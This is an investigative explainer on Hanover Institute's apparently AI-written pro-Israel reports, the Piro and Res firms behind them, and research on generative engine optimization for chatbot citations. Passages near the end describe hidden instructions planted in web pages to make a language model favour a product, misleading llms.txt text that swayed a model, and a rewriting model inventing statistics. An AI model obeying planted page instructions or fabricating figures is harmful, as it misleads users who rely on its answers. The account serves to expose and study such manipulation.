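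The programme's pages had begun to look like Hanover's before Hanover's burst of publishing. Culturavia (2026), an article of 15 July on Christians in Israel, has a publication date, a date of last update, a table of contents and a list of key takeaways, as a Hanover report does. This similarity doesn't mean that the same people made both, because marketers commonly recommend such layouts and the technical traces on Hanover's site led to Res, not to Market Brew.

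At the foot of their pages, both firms carry the notice required by US law. Clock Tower X's is more direct because it states that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel", while Hanover's describes the link to Israel through Havas and LaPam. But Hanover also discusses its government funding on separate pages.

Clock Tower X sent material to the Justice Department every few days during the summer of 2026, which partly supports Parscale's claim of transparency. But the email promoting The Truth About Iran is dated 22 April, and the firm filed it on 29 May (Clock Tower X, 2026). Unless the firm had already filed another copy, it missed the 48-hour deadline by more than a month. The text messages raise a more basic problem, because Friends for Peace does not appear to exist as a registered company or charity. When the Wall Street Journal asked Parscale whether it was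 a real organisation, he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?"

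## What the reports say and how they were produced

Hanover published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to a Guardian count cited by Wullman. They ran to more than 560,000 words. Hanover published 73 of them, totaling almost 354,000 words, on 12 and 13 August.

That is about 4,500 words a report and nearly 14 reports a day. On the two busiest days, a new report appeared every 40 minutes on average, nights included. The other 51 came out over seven days, about seven a day.

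These figures describe the pace of publishing, and many of the reports may have been written earlier. But even if the work began on 25 June, the earliest known date on a Hanover report, the output averaged about 11,000 words a day, including weekends. Ten people could type that much but would have had little time to research a new subject for each report. Piro has named only a handful of people on the whole account.

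### One report from headline to source list

*Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?*, dated 10 August, deals with one of the gravest accusations against Israel and has most of the features typical of Hanover's reports. Below the headline, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy answers in one paragraph that no court has entered a verdict, and that the furthest any court has gone is the International Criminal Court (ICC) issuing arrest warrants in November 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. The institute adds that three investigative bodies have found war crimes, and that Israel recorded 1,778,363 metric tons of food entering Gaza.

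Five "key findings" follow, then eight sections with questions as headings, a format that may also encourage chatbots to cite the report. The first four sections cover the law and the investigators' findings. The next three give Israel's aid figures, UN estimates of damage, and the dispute over whether the war amounts to genocide. The eighth is on a different subject, whether "this framing" coincides with shifts in attitudes toward Jews. The report then has a methodology, a conclusion, eight frequently asked questions that mostly repeat the sections, and a list of 13 sources.

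Much of what the reports say is fair. Hanover names and dates the findings of the UN Commission of Inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, and includes the commission's estimate that 90% of Gaza's schools and universities were damaged or destroyed. It labels Israel's figures unverified and explains that suppliers declared the weight of the food themselves. A patient reader would learn that the accusations are serious and that several investigators support them.

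The source list is less balanced. Five of the 13 entries come from Israeli government bodies, and three more come from organisations that generally defend Israel: the American Jewish Committee, the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, and NGO Monitor. The list omits the UN commission, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the ICC's decision, although the text relies on all four. 404 Media also found that Hanover's articles cite real sources without linking to them. Readers can therefore look up Israel's reply more easily than the accusations.

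Responsible Statecraft reported that Hanover claims its "cited research is peer-reviewed and academic" but often cites the Israeli military and Foreign Ministry. The war crimes report has three peer-reviewed sources, all about hostility toward Jews rather than conduct in Gaza. Hanover marks two of them "abstract-sourced", meaning it took the details from the papers' summaries.

### Where the report goes wrong

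Hanover's outline of the law is mostly right. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, sets a low standard of proof for an arrest warrant, a higher one for confirming the charges and the highest for a conviction. But Hanover's description of the warrants has a serious omission for a report on war crimes. It mentions the war crime of starvation and crimes against humanity, but not that the judges also found reasonable grounds to believe both men were responsible for a second war crime, intentionally directing attacks against civilians.

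Hanover also gets the Rome Statute wrong when it states that a case "cannot advance to the confirmation of charges" until the suspects are arrested. Article 61 allows judges to hold that hearing without a suspect who has fled or can't be found, and the ICC did so in September 2025 for Joseph Kony, a Ugandan rebel leader. The judges might not extend this to politicians whose whereabouts are well known, so Hanover's prediction could still be right.

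Hanover prints the food figure at least six times, mainly as Israel's answer to the allegation of starvation. The figure covers 10 October 2025 to 7 June 2026, after a ceasefire had begun, while the ICC's warrants cover October 2023 to May 2024. Food that arrived more than 16 months later can't show whether Israel deliberately starved people during that period. Hanover usually gives the dates but never points out the mismatch. A table further down includes a figure from the relevant months, 70,000 tons of aid by mid-December 2023, but the opening paragraph gives only the much larger, later figure.

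The section on genocide is selective too. It sets Amnesty and the UN commission against the American Jewish Committee and the Jerusalem Center, which makes the two sides look evenly matched. It leaves out the genocide case that South Africa brought against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023.

The report ends with a 2022 study of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets. Hanover accurately reports its main figure from the study, that the researchers judged 26.9% of 1,504 British comments antisemitic, but its interpretation of the study is flawed. In the conclusion, it says a legal term is spreading faster than courts can apply it, and claims that the researchers found this term in ordinary comment threads "with older material attached to it".

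Hanover charts six categories from the study, and none tracks the term "war crimes". The closest is "child murder or blood libel", which includes the claim that Israel deliberately kills children. It appeared in about 33 (8.1%) of the antisemitic British comments. People posted them over four days in May 2021, more than two years before the war in Gaza.

Most of the faults in this report are therefore in selection and framing, and the clear factual error about the treaty is small. The overall effect is still considerable, because a reader who came to learn about war crimes finishes on a question about which part of the accusation is "the charge" and which is "the freight it picks up on the way".

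### Three recurring devices

The Guardian counted how often some of these habits recur, and Wullman gives the results. The shares in the last column are each count divided by 124.

| Device | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Noting that no court has issued a final verdict | 20 | 16% |
| Attributing figures to "a party to the events" | 55 | 44% |
| Citing the 2022 study of Facebook comments | 88 | 71% |

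It is usually true that no court has ruled, and a careful writer should say so. But this shifts the question from what the evidence shows to whether a judge has convicted anyone. The ICC does not hold trials in a defendant's absence, as Hanover itself explains, so it can't reach a verdict on the two men while they avoid arrest. Until then, Hanover's answer would stay the same however much evidence investigators collected.

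404 Media quoted a more extreme version from an article about starvation in Gaza. Five organisations had concluded in six documents that Israel was restricting food, and Hanover objected that adding another "does not convert an organizational determination into an adjudicated finding". 404 Media compared Hanover's prose to "word salad nonsense". That is a little unfair, because the argument is convoluted but makes sense, and it is legally correct. But people normally have more reason to believe a conclusion when several organisations investigate and agree on it, and Hanover's wording obscures this.

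The phrase "a party to the events" is more defensible, because readers should know when a government is reporting on its own war. According to Wullman, Hanover applies it to Israeli figures as well as Palestinian ones. It appears in the subheading of Hanover Institute's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026), where it applies to nearly all the counts.

The label's weakness is that it makes all such figures look equally doubtful. Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) gives the Gaza health ministry's count of 71,667 people killed by 30 January 2026 and the Israeli military's internal estimate of about 70,000. A household survey in *The Lancet Global Health* estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, more than a year earlier. The Israeli estimate and the independent survey therefore support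 the ministry's count, which is probably too low. The report gives no such support for Israel's food figures, yet it labels them in much the same way.

Hanover cited the Facebook study 454 times, or about five times in each report that used it. The study is too weak to rely on so heavily. The researchers cautioned that they would have needed more data for statistically significant results. They also thought the British pages might attract commenters from around the world, which could partly explain why the British share was twice the French and German ones. They classified the apartheid comparison as antisemitic in itself, which many scholars dispute. Hanover mentions that the coding scheme follows the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, but in the war crimes report it doesn't explain why that definition is controversial.

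### Hanover's own studies

Some of the reports present original research. Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) began with the 40 most-viewed videos from YouTube searches for phrases such as "gaza explained". It kept the 36 with English captions, which had 127.5 million views between them. An unnamed AI model read each transcript and flagged 72 statements in which a narrator stated a contested claim as fact instead of attributing it to someone.

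A stricter check left 50 of the 72 statements, drawn from 19 of the 36 videos. Hanover classed 30 as favouring the Palestinian narrative, 19 as favouring the Israeli one and one as neither. It also looked at 555 sentences describing violence, which named Israel as the actor 206 times and Palestinians or Hamas 198 times. Hanover did not call the videos biased, and it warned that what actually happened affects such counts.

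The main problem is the category of "contested" claims. In one of Hanover's examples, a Guardian video stated that Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians and that the real toll was likely much higher. Hanover counted this as a verdict for the Palestinian side. Four days after the study's last update, Hanover published the Hanover Institute report, which included the Israeli military's own estimate of about 70,000. Under this method, a narrator can count as taking sides by stating something true without attributing it.

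The account of the method also has gaps. Hanover writes that it matched every flagged statement to an exact quotation, but it reports only 44 matches out of 50. It calls the sample reproducible, but it gives only examples of the search phrases and doesn't list the 36 videos. It also doesn't report how often a human reader agreed with the AI model, so the 50 verdicts are best treated as a rough estimate.

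Other studies deal with antisemitism and hardly mention Israel. Hanover Institute's *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026) examined the 123 top Google results for 14 questions about whether a hidden group of financiers controls the world's money. Of these, 117 rejected the idea or answered with plain facts, and one affirmed it. It also examined 690 posts and comments in an online conspiracy community, of which 300 affirmed the idea and 46 rejected it.

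This contrast is believable but unsurprising, because the researchers searched a conspiracy community for terms such as "Rothschild". Hanover admits that the result describes that conversation, not the whole platform. In a similar exercise, the Hanover Institute asked ChatGPT 20 questions about the Rothschild family. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit posts affirmed it by about seven to one. Whoever ran these studies was already asking chatbots batches of questions and recording the answers.

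Hanover Institute's *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026) reports that searches for "anti-Zionism" rose about 209% in a year. It lists anti-Zionism among antisemitic narratives, although another Hanover report describes the dispute over whether anti-Zionism is antisemitic as unsettled. A rise in searches doesn't show that the people searching agree with the idea.

### A report that misread its sources

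The report on racial bias in chatbots has more basic errors, though it predates the July order and may not be typical of the later ones. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy opens it by claiming that attempts to make six AI models produce biased content succeeded "between 0% and 76%" of the time depending on the model, with an average of 75.7%. The average can't be that close to the top of the range if one of the six models scored zero.

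*Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs* (Saeed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) tested the models in eight categories, including one it called anti-Semitism. The range of 0% to 76% covers only that category, while the average covers all eight. The published average of 75.7% is also wrong as a figure for six models. The totals in the paper give about 65%, and 75.7% is correct only if Anthropic's Claude, by far the most resistant model, is left out. Hanover copied this error from the paper, but mixed up the range itself.

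Hanover also misrepresented the purpose of the study, which was to investigate bias against Arabs. Saeed and colleagues chose the eight categories from common stereotypes about Arabs, and their main finding was that the models cast Arabs as the worse group about 43% of the time and Westerners about 22%. The anti-Semitism category therefore probably measures how readily a model portrays Arabs as antisemitic, but Hanover presents it as measuring how readily a model produces antisemitic content, which is nearly the reverse. The word "Arab" appears in Hanover's report only in the list of sources, as part of the paper's title.

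Another claim is that researchers probed ten chatbots and got at least one toxic response in 70,477 of 75,960 attempts. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023) did collect responses from ten models, but all 75,960 of these attempts were on Google's PaLM 2. Two other models tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, mostly avoided toxic responses. The researchers also noted that PaLM 2's safeguards had become stronger since the study.

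Hanover describes its evidence as tests of "today's leading AI chatbots" and says it relies only on studies of current systems, but PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and the newest model in the study by Saeed and colleagues is from 2024. Both were several generations old by August 2026.

### Evidence of machine writing

Two outlets tested Hanover's reports with programs that estimate whether an AI model wrote a text. 404 Media tested three articles with Pangram, which labelled everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 randomly chosen articles with GPTZero, which labelled 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence.

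Developers build such a detector much like a spam filter. They collect texts by people and texts by language models, ideally on the same subjects, and adjust the program until it can tell the two apart. The program learns statistical patterns, such as common words, typical sentence shapes, and how predictable each word is from the ones before it. It then calculates a score for each new text, and the developer decides how high the score must be for the text to be labelled "AI-written". A higher threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through.

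Longer texts are easier to judge because they contain more of these habits, so Hanover's reports should be well suited to this kind of test. Bibliographies are poorly suited to it because a list of names and titles reads much the same whoever compiles it, and other people wrote the titles. Pangram's result for the bibliographies is therefore poor evidence that a person compiled them.

Neither outlet gave an error rate. Responsible Statecraft said only that GPTZero claims a low rate of false positives, which are human texts that the program wrongly labels as AI. Pangram has advertised a rate of about one in 10,000. Companies' figures may not hold for unusual kinds of writing, and they go out of date as new language models appear. Early detectors wrongly flagged many essays by people writing in a second language.

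Suppose GPTZero wrongly flags one human text in 20, which is a pessimistic assumption. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of it flagging 12 human-written articles out of 12 would be 0.05^12, or about one in four quadrillion. They would not be independent here, because Hanover's reports share a template and a stiff, repetitive style, so whatever caused one false flag could cause all 12. Pangram's result reduces this concern because a different company trained Pangram, though both programs could have the same weakness.

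The samples are also small. With 12 out of 12 flagged, we can be 95% confident that GPTZero would flag at least 78% of the reports then on the site. For three out of three, the equivalent figure is only 37%. 404 Media also didn't explain how it picked its articles.

Some of Hanover's wording also suggests that a language model wrote the text. In its report on civilian deaths, the Hanover Institute says a damaging figure is "usable as a concession" because it comes from the Israeli military's own records. The next paragraph contains the instruction "Cite each with its window", meaning the dates each figure covers. These phrases sound like directions to a writer on how to handle awkward facts, and a language model could easily have copied them from its instructions into the text. A human writer with a similar brief could have made the same mistake, though that is less likely.

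Together with the pace of publishing, this makes it very likely that AI wrote most of the text. It is much less clear how much people contributed, because a detector would give the same result whether a researcher had chosen the sources and checked each number or nobody had read the report before it went online. The errors about PaLM 2 and the study of Arabs suggest that any checking was light, at least for that report. Hanover discloses that an AI model classified the material in its Hanover Institute study of explainer videos, but doesn't state in the methodology whether AI also wrote the report.

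### "Accurate, sourced facts"

Rosenberg described Piro's work as "accurate, sourced facts." According to Wullman's summary, the Guardian concluded that the reports consistently frame evidence in ways that blunt criticism of Israel. Both descriptions could be true, because a writer can mislead readers with accurate facts by choosing which ones to include and where to put them.

The best evidence for Rosenberg is that Hanover published findings Israel's government would not welcome. In its report on civilian deaths, the Hanover Institute answers "Yes" to the question of whether most of those killed in Gaza were civilians. It cites press reports about an internal Israeli military database that put the civilian share at 83%, and at 15 out of 16 for the months after March 2025. Israeli leaders have publicly claimed a far lower share.

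Even so, the headline question is whether the campaign was "unrestrained against an undefended population". Few critics of Israel claim that Gaza had no fighters, so Hanover could rebut "undefended" just by showing that Hamas had some. The report also claims that Israel "maintains, publishes and audits" its aid records, right after stating that nobody has independently verified them. It then discusses the Facebook study and ends with the question of whether the numbers or the language shape what people believe about Jews.

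The report on American universities is similar. It contradicts Netanyahu on foreign donations, but the Hanover Institute found that one suspected factor, the protests of spring 2024, did rise and fall with antisemitic incidents. Those protests were largely against Israel's war in Gaza, so the finding does little to hurt Israel's case.

Responsible Statecraft gives a simpler example. In an article on whether the Israeli military is the world's most moral army, Hanover cites a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews agreed that it is. The figure may well be accurate and properly sourced, but it shows what Israeli Jews think of the army, not how the army behaves.

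## How pages are built for chatbots to cite

Hanover's question headlines, opening summaries and source lists follow common advice for generative engine optimization (GEO). Gizmodo describes the practice as related to search engine optimization and notes that many others besides Israel use it. Most GEO sales material targets companies that want chatbots to recommend their products.

### The working cycle

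A marketer chooses the questions that matter to a client, then finds out which pages chatbots already use to answer them. The marketer writes a page that fits one of the questions, publishes it, and asks the chatbots again to see whether they cite it. If they don't, the marketer revises the page or writes another.

Piro sells this cycle as "AI Story Optimization". Its sales page, *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, divides the work into five parts called Listen, Measure, Create, Defend and Orchestrate. Res, the Seattle start-up whose technical traces Politico found on Hanover's site, sells something similar under the slogan "Get recommended by AI", according to NoonPost.

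**Choosing the questions.** Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn, in a post quoted by 404 Media, that Piro looks for places where a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing". Matching a page to a user's question is difficult because chatbots often search for something other than the user's exact words. NoonPost, citing OpenAI's documentation, says ChatGPT can turn one question into several search queries, review the results and search again. A question about whether Israel is starving Gaza might lead to separate searches about aid deliveries, famine reports and court rulings. A site with a page on each of these has more chances to match a search than a site with one long article, which may be why so many of Hanover's reports overlap.

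**Finding the pages chatbots already use.** Piro says it monitors Reddit, YouTube, review sites and publishers. On another page, quoted by 404 Media, Piro claims to score each source by how much it influences chatbots' answers. An outsider can estimate this influence by asking chatbots many questions and counting how often they cite each site, but the count doesn't show how much a chatbot relied on each one.

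Some of Hanover's studies resemble this research, notably its comparison of ChatGPT with Reddit and its study of YouTube explainers. Reddit and YouTube are the first two places on Piro's list. Piro may have turned its market research into reports, but nothing published confirms this.

Piro promises content "engineered to be lifted into an answer", and NoonPost found that Res describes some of its content as "designed for extraction". Both phrases refer to the way many retrieval systems cut a page into passages and give the model only a few of them. Each passage therefore has to make sense without the paragraphs before it. A short paragraph that repeats the question's wording and gives a dated figure does this. Caveats elsewhere on the page can easily be left out.

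According to NoonPost, Piro publishes either on the client's own website or on "third-party sites it creates". The sales page justifies going beyond the client's site by claiming, based on unnamed "industry estimates", that most of what shapes an AI recommendation is content the client doesn't own. Hanover fits the third-party option, since it makes Israel's case under another name.

**Measuring and revising.** Piro tracks how often chatbots cite a client and how often they cite named competitors. If a competitor gains ground, Piro promises a reply that is "published and cited before the week is out". As proof, its page describes an unnamed brand that went from nearly invisible to "the story an AI engine tells" within a week. This is a marketing claim, and Piro doesn't say how many questions it asked or how often the chatbot repeated the result. Chatbot answers vary from day to day, so one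 favourable answer is weak evidence.

Res has a more specific case study, which NoonPost also treats as marketing. Res says it published about 70 pieces over six weeks for a cybersecurity company, and that the share of test questions for which chatbots cited the client rose from 14% to 75%. Res took these measurements itself. If it wrote the pages to match its own test questions, a large rise is unsurprising and doesn't show much about whether chatbots would cite the client when customers ask their own questions. A cybersecurity niche is also probably much less crowded than the topic of Gaza, on which news organisations, UN agencies and human rights groups have been publishing for years.

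Res's client received fewer than two pieces a day, while Hanover published nearly 14. The traces on Hanover's site don't show how much of the work Res did, if any.

### The original experiments

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term GEO and the field's best-known figures in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries, ranging from ordinary Google and Bing searches to Oxford essay questions, and used 1,000 of them for the main test. For each query, they took the text of Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write an answer with citations. Then a language model rewrote one randomly chosen page of the five, and GPT-3.5 answered again.

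The researchers needed a way to measure how visible a page was in an answer. Their main measure, the position-adjusted word count, gives a source credit for each sentence that cites it, with more credit for long sentences and for early ones:

visibility of a source = sum of [words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ n)] ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the source. If a sentence cites several sources, they share its words equally. The paper doesn't define n, but it probably means the number of sentences in the answer.

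Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words, and each cites a different source. Plain word count gives each source a score of 0.20. The position adjustment gives the source in the first sentence 20 × e^(−1/5) ÷ 100, or about 0.16, and the source in the last sentence 20 × e^(−5/5) ÷ 100, or about 0.07. The first source counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescaled each answer's scores to add up to 1, which gives these two sources about 0.29 and 0.13.

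The table shows the average scores as percentages. With five sources, an equal share would be 20.

| Rewriting method | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | +10% |
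| Use unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Add more of the query's keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

The 40% figure that marketers and journalists often repeat is a relative increase. The best method raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, or about eight percentage points. The figure does not mean that chatbots were 40% more likely to find the page, because every page in the test was already among the five that GPT-3.5 received.

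The team also tried some methods on Perplexity, a commercial chatbot. The 37% improvement NoonPost quotes for Perplexity came from adding statistics, and it is based on GPT-3.5's ratings of qualities such as relevance and influence. On the position-adjusted word count, adding statistics raised the score by only 9% and adding quotations raised it by about 21%.

Neither measure shows whether the answer supported the source's claims. An answer that quoted Hanover at length and then explained why its figures were misleading would still give Hanover a high score. Later researchers have kept using the word-count measures. *AutoGEO*, a method described in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), adds a separate score for how useful the answer is.

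### What later studies found

Later studies have mostly found less benefit from rewriting text alone. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2023 methods and two new ones on more than 1,900 queries, covering product recommendations and factual questions. It measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. Only three of 54 cases showed a statistically significant gain, all for product queries on GPT-4o-mini. No rewriting method produced a significant gain on the other model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

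Debate questions are the closest in this study to questions about Gaza. For these questions, adding statistics moved a page down by 0.8 places on average, although in 2023 Aggarwal and colleagues had listed debate among the subjects where statistics helped most. Alice Lee of NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which fits the 2023 results better than this study's.

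Puerto and colleagues argue that the two studies don't conflict, because a source can get more words in an answer without the model citing it earlier. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since the 2023 scores also rose when the researchers took position into account. The two studies also used different models, all now well out of date.

In Puerto and colleagues' tests, the order in which the model received the pages mattered more than rewriting them. On debate questions, putting a page first moved its citation up by 1.5 places. The best rewriting method moved it up by 0.3, which was not statistically significant. A search engine normally decides the order, so ordinary search ranking still matters a great deal.

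Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, studied this earlier stage. They built a search system over about 171,000 web pages, rewrote pages that had been reaching the model, and ran the searches again. Rewriting only the body text brought marginal gains in the answers and made some pages drop out of the search results. Fewer pages dropped out when the rewriting also covered titles, headings, page descriptions and the hidden labels that websites provide for search engines.

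Their search system helps explain why. It ranks pages separately by fields such as title, headings and body text, mainly by how well the words match the query, and then combines the ranks. Each rank adds 1 ÷ (k + rank) to the score, where k is a constant, often 60. With two fields and k set to 60, a page that ranks first by title and 50th by body text scores 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.0255, while a page that ranks 20th on both scores 0.0250. A high title rank can therefore make up for a lower body-text rank. That favours Hanover's habit of using the likely question as the headline. However, Kim and colleagues built a simulation, and commercial search engines use many other signals.

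The best evidence on current chatbots comes from *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented 80 brands. For each brand, they published an original product page and five rewrites, each made with a different GEO method. The products had identical specifications and almost identical prices. ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok then read the live pages and ranked them.

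A method called CORE, which repeatedly ranks the text with a model and revises it, did far better than the others. Its version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. The version with added statistics came first for only 5% to 11%, though its average rank was still better than the original page's.

This is the strongest support so far for the last two steps of the vendors' cycle, but the test favored CORE. Some of the researchers who ran the test also invented CORE, and they gave it an extra round of feedback from ChatGPT's live rankings. When ChatGPT had to start from a brand's main page instead of a list of product links, CORE's share fell from 76% to 46%. On Gemini, its share fell to 24% and 29% with the links in two fixed orders.

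Any two of the chatbots also chose the same winner for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly instead of visiting the pages, ranked CORE's version last on average and chose the original most often. A page tuned for ChatGPT could therefore do badly on another system.

Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the web addresses and told them to use only those pages. Their results show what can happen once a chatbot has a page, but not whether it would find Hanover among everything written about Gaza. Product descriptions also differ from political claims, for which a chatbot may look for official or well-known sources.

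### When competitors do the same

If every site uses the same technique, most of the advantage disappears. Puerto and colleagues applied the two most successful methods to a growing share of competing product pages, from one in ten to all ten. The average gain shrank steadily towards zero, because one page can only move up the list if another moves down.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that some pages gained visibility and others lost it even when all five used the same method at once. When every page added citations, the one Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They saw this as good for small businesses. It would help a new propaganda site just as much, provided the site could reach the top five.

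Journalists and the UN usually aren't competing in this way, since they write for other purposes. On questions about Gaza, a publisher that uses GEO may therefore keep its advantage longer than a company whose rivals have all hired an agency. Hanover's and Clock Tower X's websites could also push each other down, which wouldn't help their shared client.

### Reputation and outside links

Search engines have long treated links from other websites as a sign of quality. Aggarwal and colleagues expected links to matter less for chatbots, because the model reads the page itself. But Kim and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Copilot relies on Bing's search results, so a site that ranks poorly on Bing may never reach the model.

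None of these experiments tested reputation directly. Kong and colleagues put every version on the same website, and Kim and colleagues' simulation ranked pages by their content, without counting links. Puerto and colleagues moved pages up and down the model's input by hand. The evidence that reputation matters is therefore indirect. Search position has a large effect, and links help determine it.

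Hanover was a new site, so few other sites probably linked to it in August. This would be a serious disadvantage for a broad query such as "Gaza war", where it would compete with every major news organisation. It would matter less for a narrow question, such as whether members of Congress backed by AIPAC vote differently on aid to Israel, because few other pages have that question as their title.

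A site can also try to look reputable. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), an overview of GEO methods, sorts edits partly by the signal they are meant to change, such as a source's apparent authority. Chatbots mostly receive text, so Hanover's red, white and blue design probably had little effect on them, but its name, footnotes and methodology sections could make a passage look like the work of a research institute. Responsible Statecraft reported that Piro advertises that it writes content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

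### Hanover's llms.txt file

Hanover's website also has a file called llms.txt, which 404 Media took as evidence that its articles are written for language models. Such a file usually sits at a fixed address on a site and contains a short description of the site and links to important pages. It is written in Markdown, a simple text format without menus, scripts or design, and is meant to let an AI system read a summary instead of working through the whole website. The older robots.txt file lists the pages that the owner would rather automated visitors left alone.

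AI companies show little sign of reading llms.txt files. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects the available evidence, most of it from marketing companies. In one test, 15 AI tools visited a web page three times each, and none requested the site's llms.txt file. The marketing software company Ahrefs looked at about 38,000 websites that had the file and found that 97% of the files received no recorded requests in May 2026. Another company, SE Ranking, examined nearly 300,000 sites and found that those with the file had no advantage in citations. Google says its search engine ignores the file for ranking.

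These samples weren't random, and the lack of a request in May doesn't rule out later use. Still, the four findings agree, so the file probably did very little for Hanover.

Hanover's llms.txt file is also weaker evidence of intent than 404 Media suggests. About 10% of the sites in SE Ranking's sample had one, as did more than a quarter of those in the Ahrefs sample. Whoever built the site either had AI systems in mind or used a standard setup that includes the file. Piro's own advertising is much better evidence of intent.

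The file could matter more if chatbots began to use it. Qian and colleagues gave a model llms.txt files containing misleading text alongside the normal evidence, and in 21 of 24 cases the model adopted the answer the text promoted. When they removed the prose and passed on only the file's links, they found no clear case of this. 404 Media did not report any misleading instructions in Hanover's file and described it only as a way to make the site easier for software to read.

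### Where clarity ends and manipulation begins

Much of GEO is ordinary good writing. Clear headings, dated figures and named sources are uncontroversial, and they help people as much as they help chatbots.

Researchers have shown that, at the other extreme, a web page can contain hidden instructions for a language model to prefer one product or mark down a competitor. Puerto and colleagues call this "black-hat" optimization. They call edits to a site's own content "white-hat" and consider them ethical because the publisher changes only its own pages. No published account of Hanover describes hidden instructions, so its reported methods are white-hat by this definition.

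But the definition covers only the technique, so a white-hat page can still contain false claims. Kong and colleagues noticed that the standard instructions for adding statistics allow the rewriting model to use hypothetical data. Their software compared the rewritten product descriptions with the specifications and flagged all 80 that had used this method. One claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention" that the specifications didn't support. Most people would call that deceptive, whether it was written for a person or a chatbot.

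Hanover is a harder case because Rosenberg defends the work as accurate, while critics object mainly to who seems to be speaking. The closest comparison is a front group, which a company or government sets up so that its arguments seem to come from someone else.

One way to judge an edit is to ask whether it would still work if readers knew who had paid for it. Question headlines and summaries would, since an Israeli government website could use them just as well, but the institute's name works only if readers and chatbots take it for an outside source. According to NoonPost, Piro creates "third-party" sites for its clients. This raises the same problem in Piro's commercial work, where US law on foreign agents wouldn't normally require any notice.

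## Whether chatbots cited the material

ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity have cited Hanover, and Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot have cited Clock Tower X's websites. Other reporters asked some of the same chatbots similar questions and got no links to these sites. The published tests were small, so they show that chatbots sometimes cite the material but not how often.

### One question, stage by stage

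The Jerusalem Post asked several chatbots, "Is the IDF [Israel Defense Forces] the most moral army?" Hanover has a report with almost the same headline. A chatbot can cite that report only if the page gets through each of several search stages.

Chatbots don't always search the web before answering. When a chatbot answers only from its training data, it doesn't link to any website. Grok's answer to The Jerusalem Post had no sources, so it doesn't show whether a search would have found Hanover. Perplexity searches the web for nearly every question, which gives a new site more chances to be cited.

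If the chatbot searches, it may split the question into several queries, as ChatGPT can. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, sometimes do the same. For the army question, Hanover's headline would closely match a search for the slogan, but UN reports and newspapers would probably rank higher in a search for investigations of Israeli conduct in Gaza.

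A search engine can return only pages it has already collected, and chatbots use different engines. Copilot relies on Bing, and Gemini on Google. Claude appeared to use Brave, a much smaller engine, according to a 2025 news report cited in a note in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Hanover could therefore be near the top of one chatbot's results and missing from another's.

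Website owners also affect what is available to chatbots. OpenAI lets them block the program that collects pages for ChatGPT's search, and many news organisations block such programs. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 0.0%. The researchers think the BBC's restrictions explain much of the gap, because companies that respect them will cite the BBC less however good their search is. Those models are now old, but each newspaper that blocks a chatbot still reduces the competition for citations faced by publishers like Piro, which want chatbots to use their work for free.

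The system then picks a few of the results and extracts passages from them. From Hanover's report on the army, it might take the sentence about the 2022 poll of Israeli Jews. It would probably leave out the footer with Piro's name, because that is irrelevant to the question.

AI companies can also rank a site lower at this stage. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude showed users low-quality sources and works to make them rarer. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and says they should provide "evidence-based information from reliable sources". That standard is hard to apply to Hanover because the site has footnotes and real figures, and its main faults are in what it includes and leaves out.

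Finally, the passages go into the model's context, the text it works from while writing. The answer may repeat Hanover's point, contradict it or leave it out. The model then adds links, which are an imperfect guide to where a claim came from. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. A link to Hanover is good evidence that the search found the page, but weaker evidence that the page changed the answer. A model can also use a page without linking to it, and a test that counts links would miss that.

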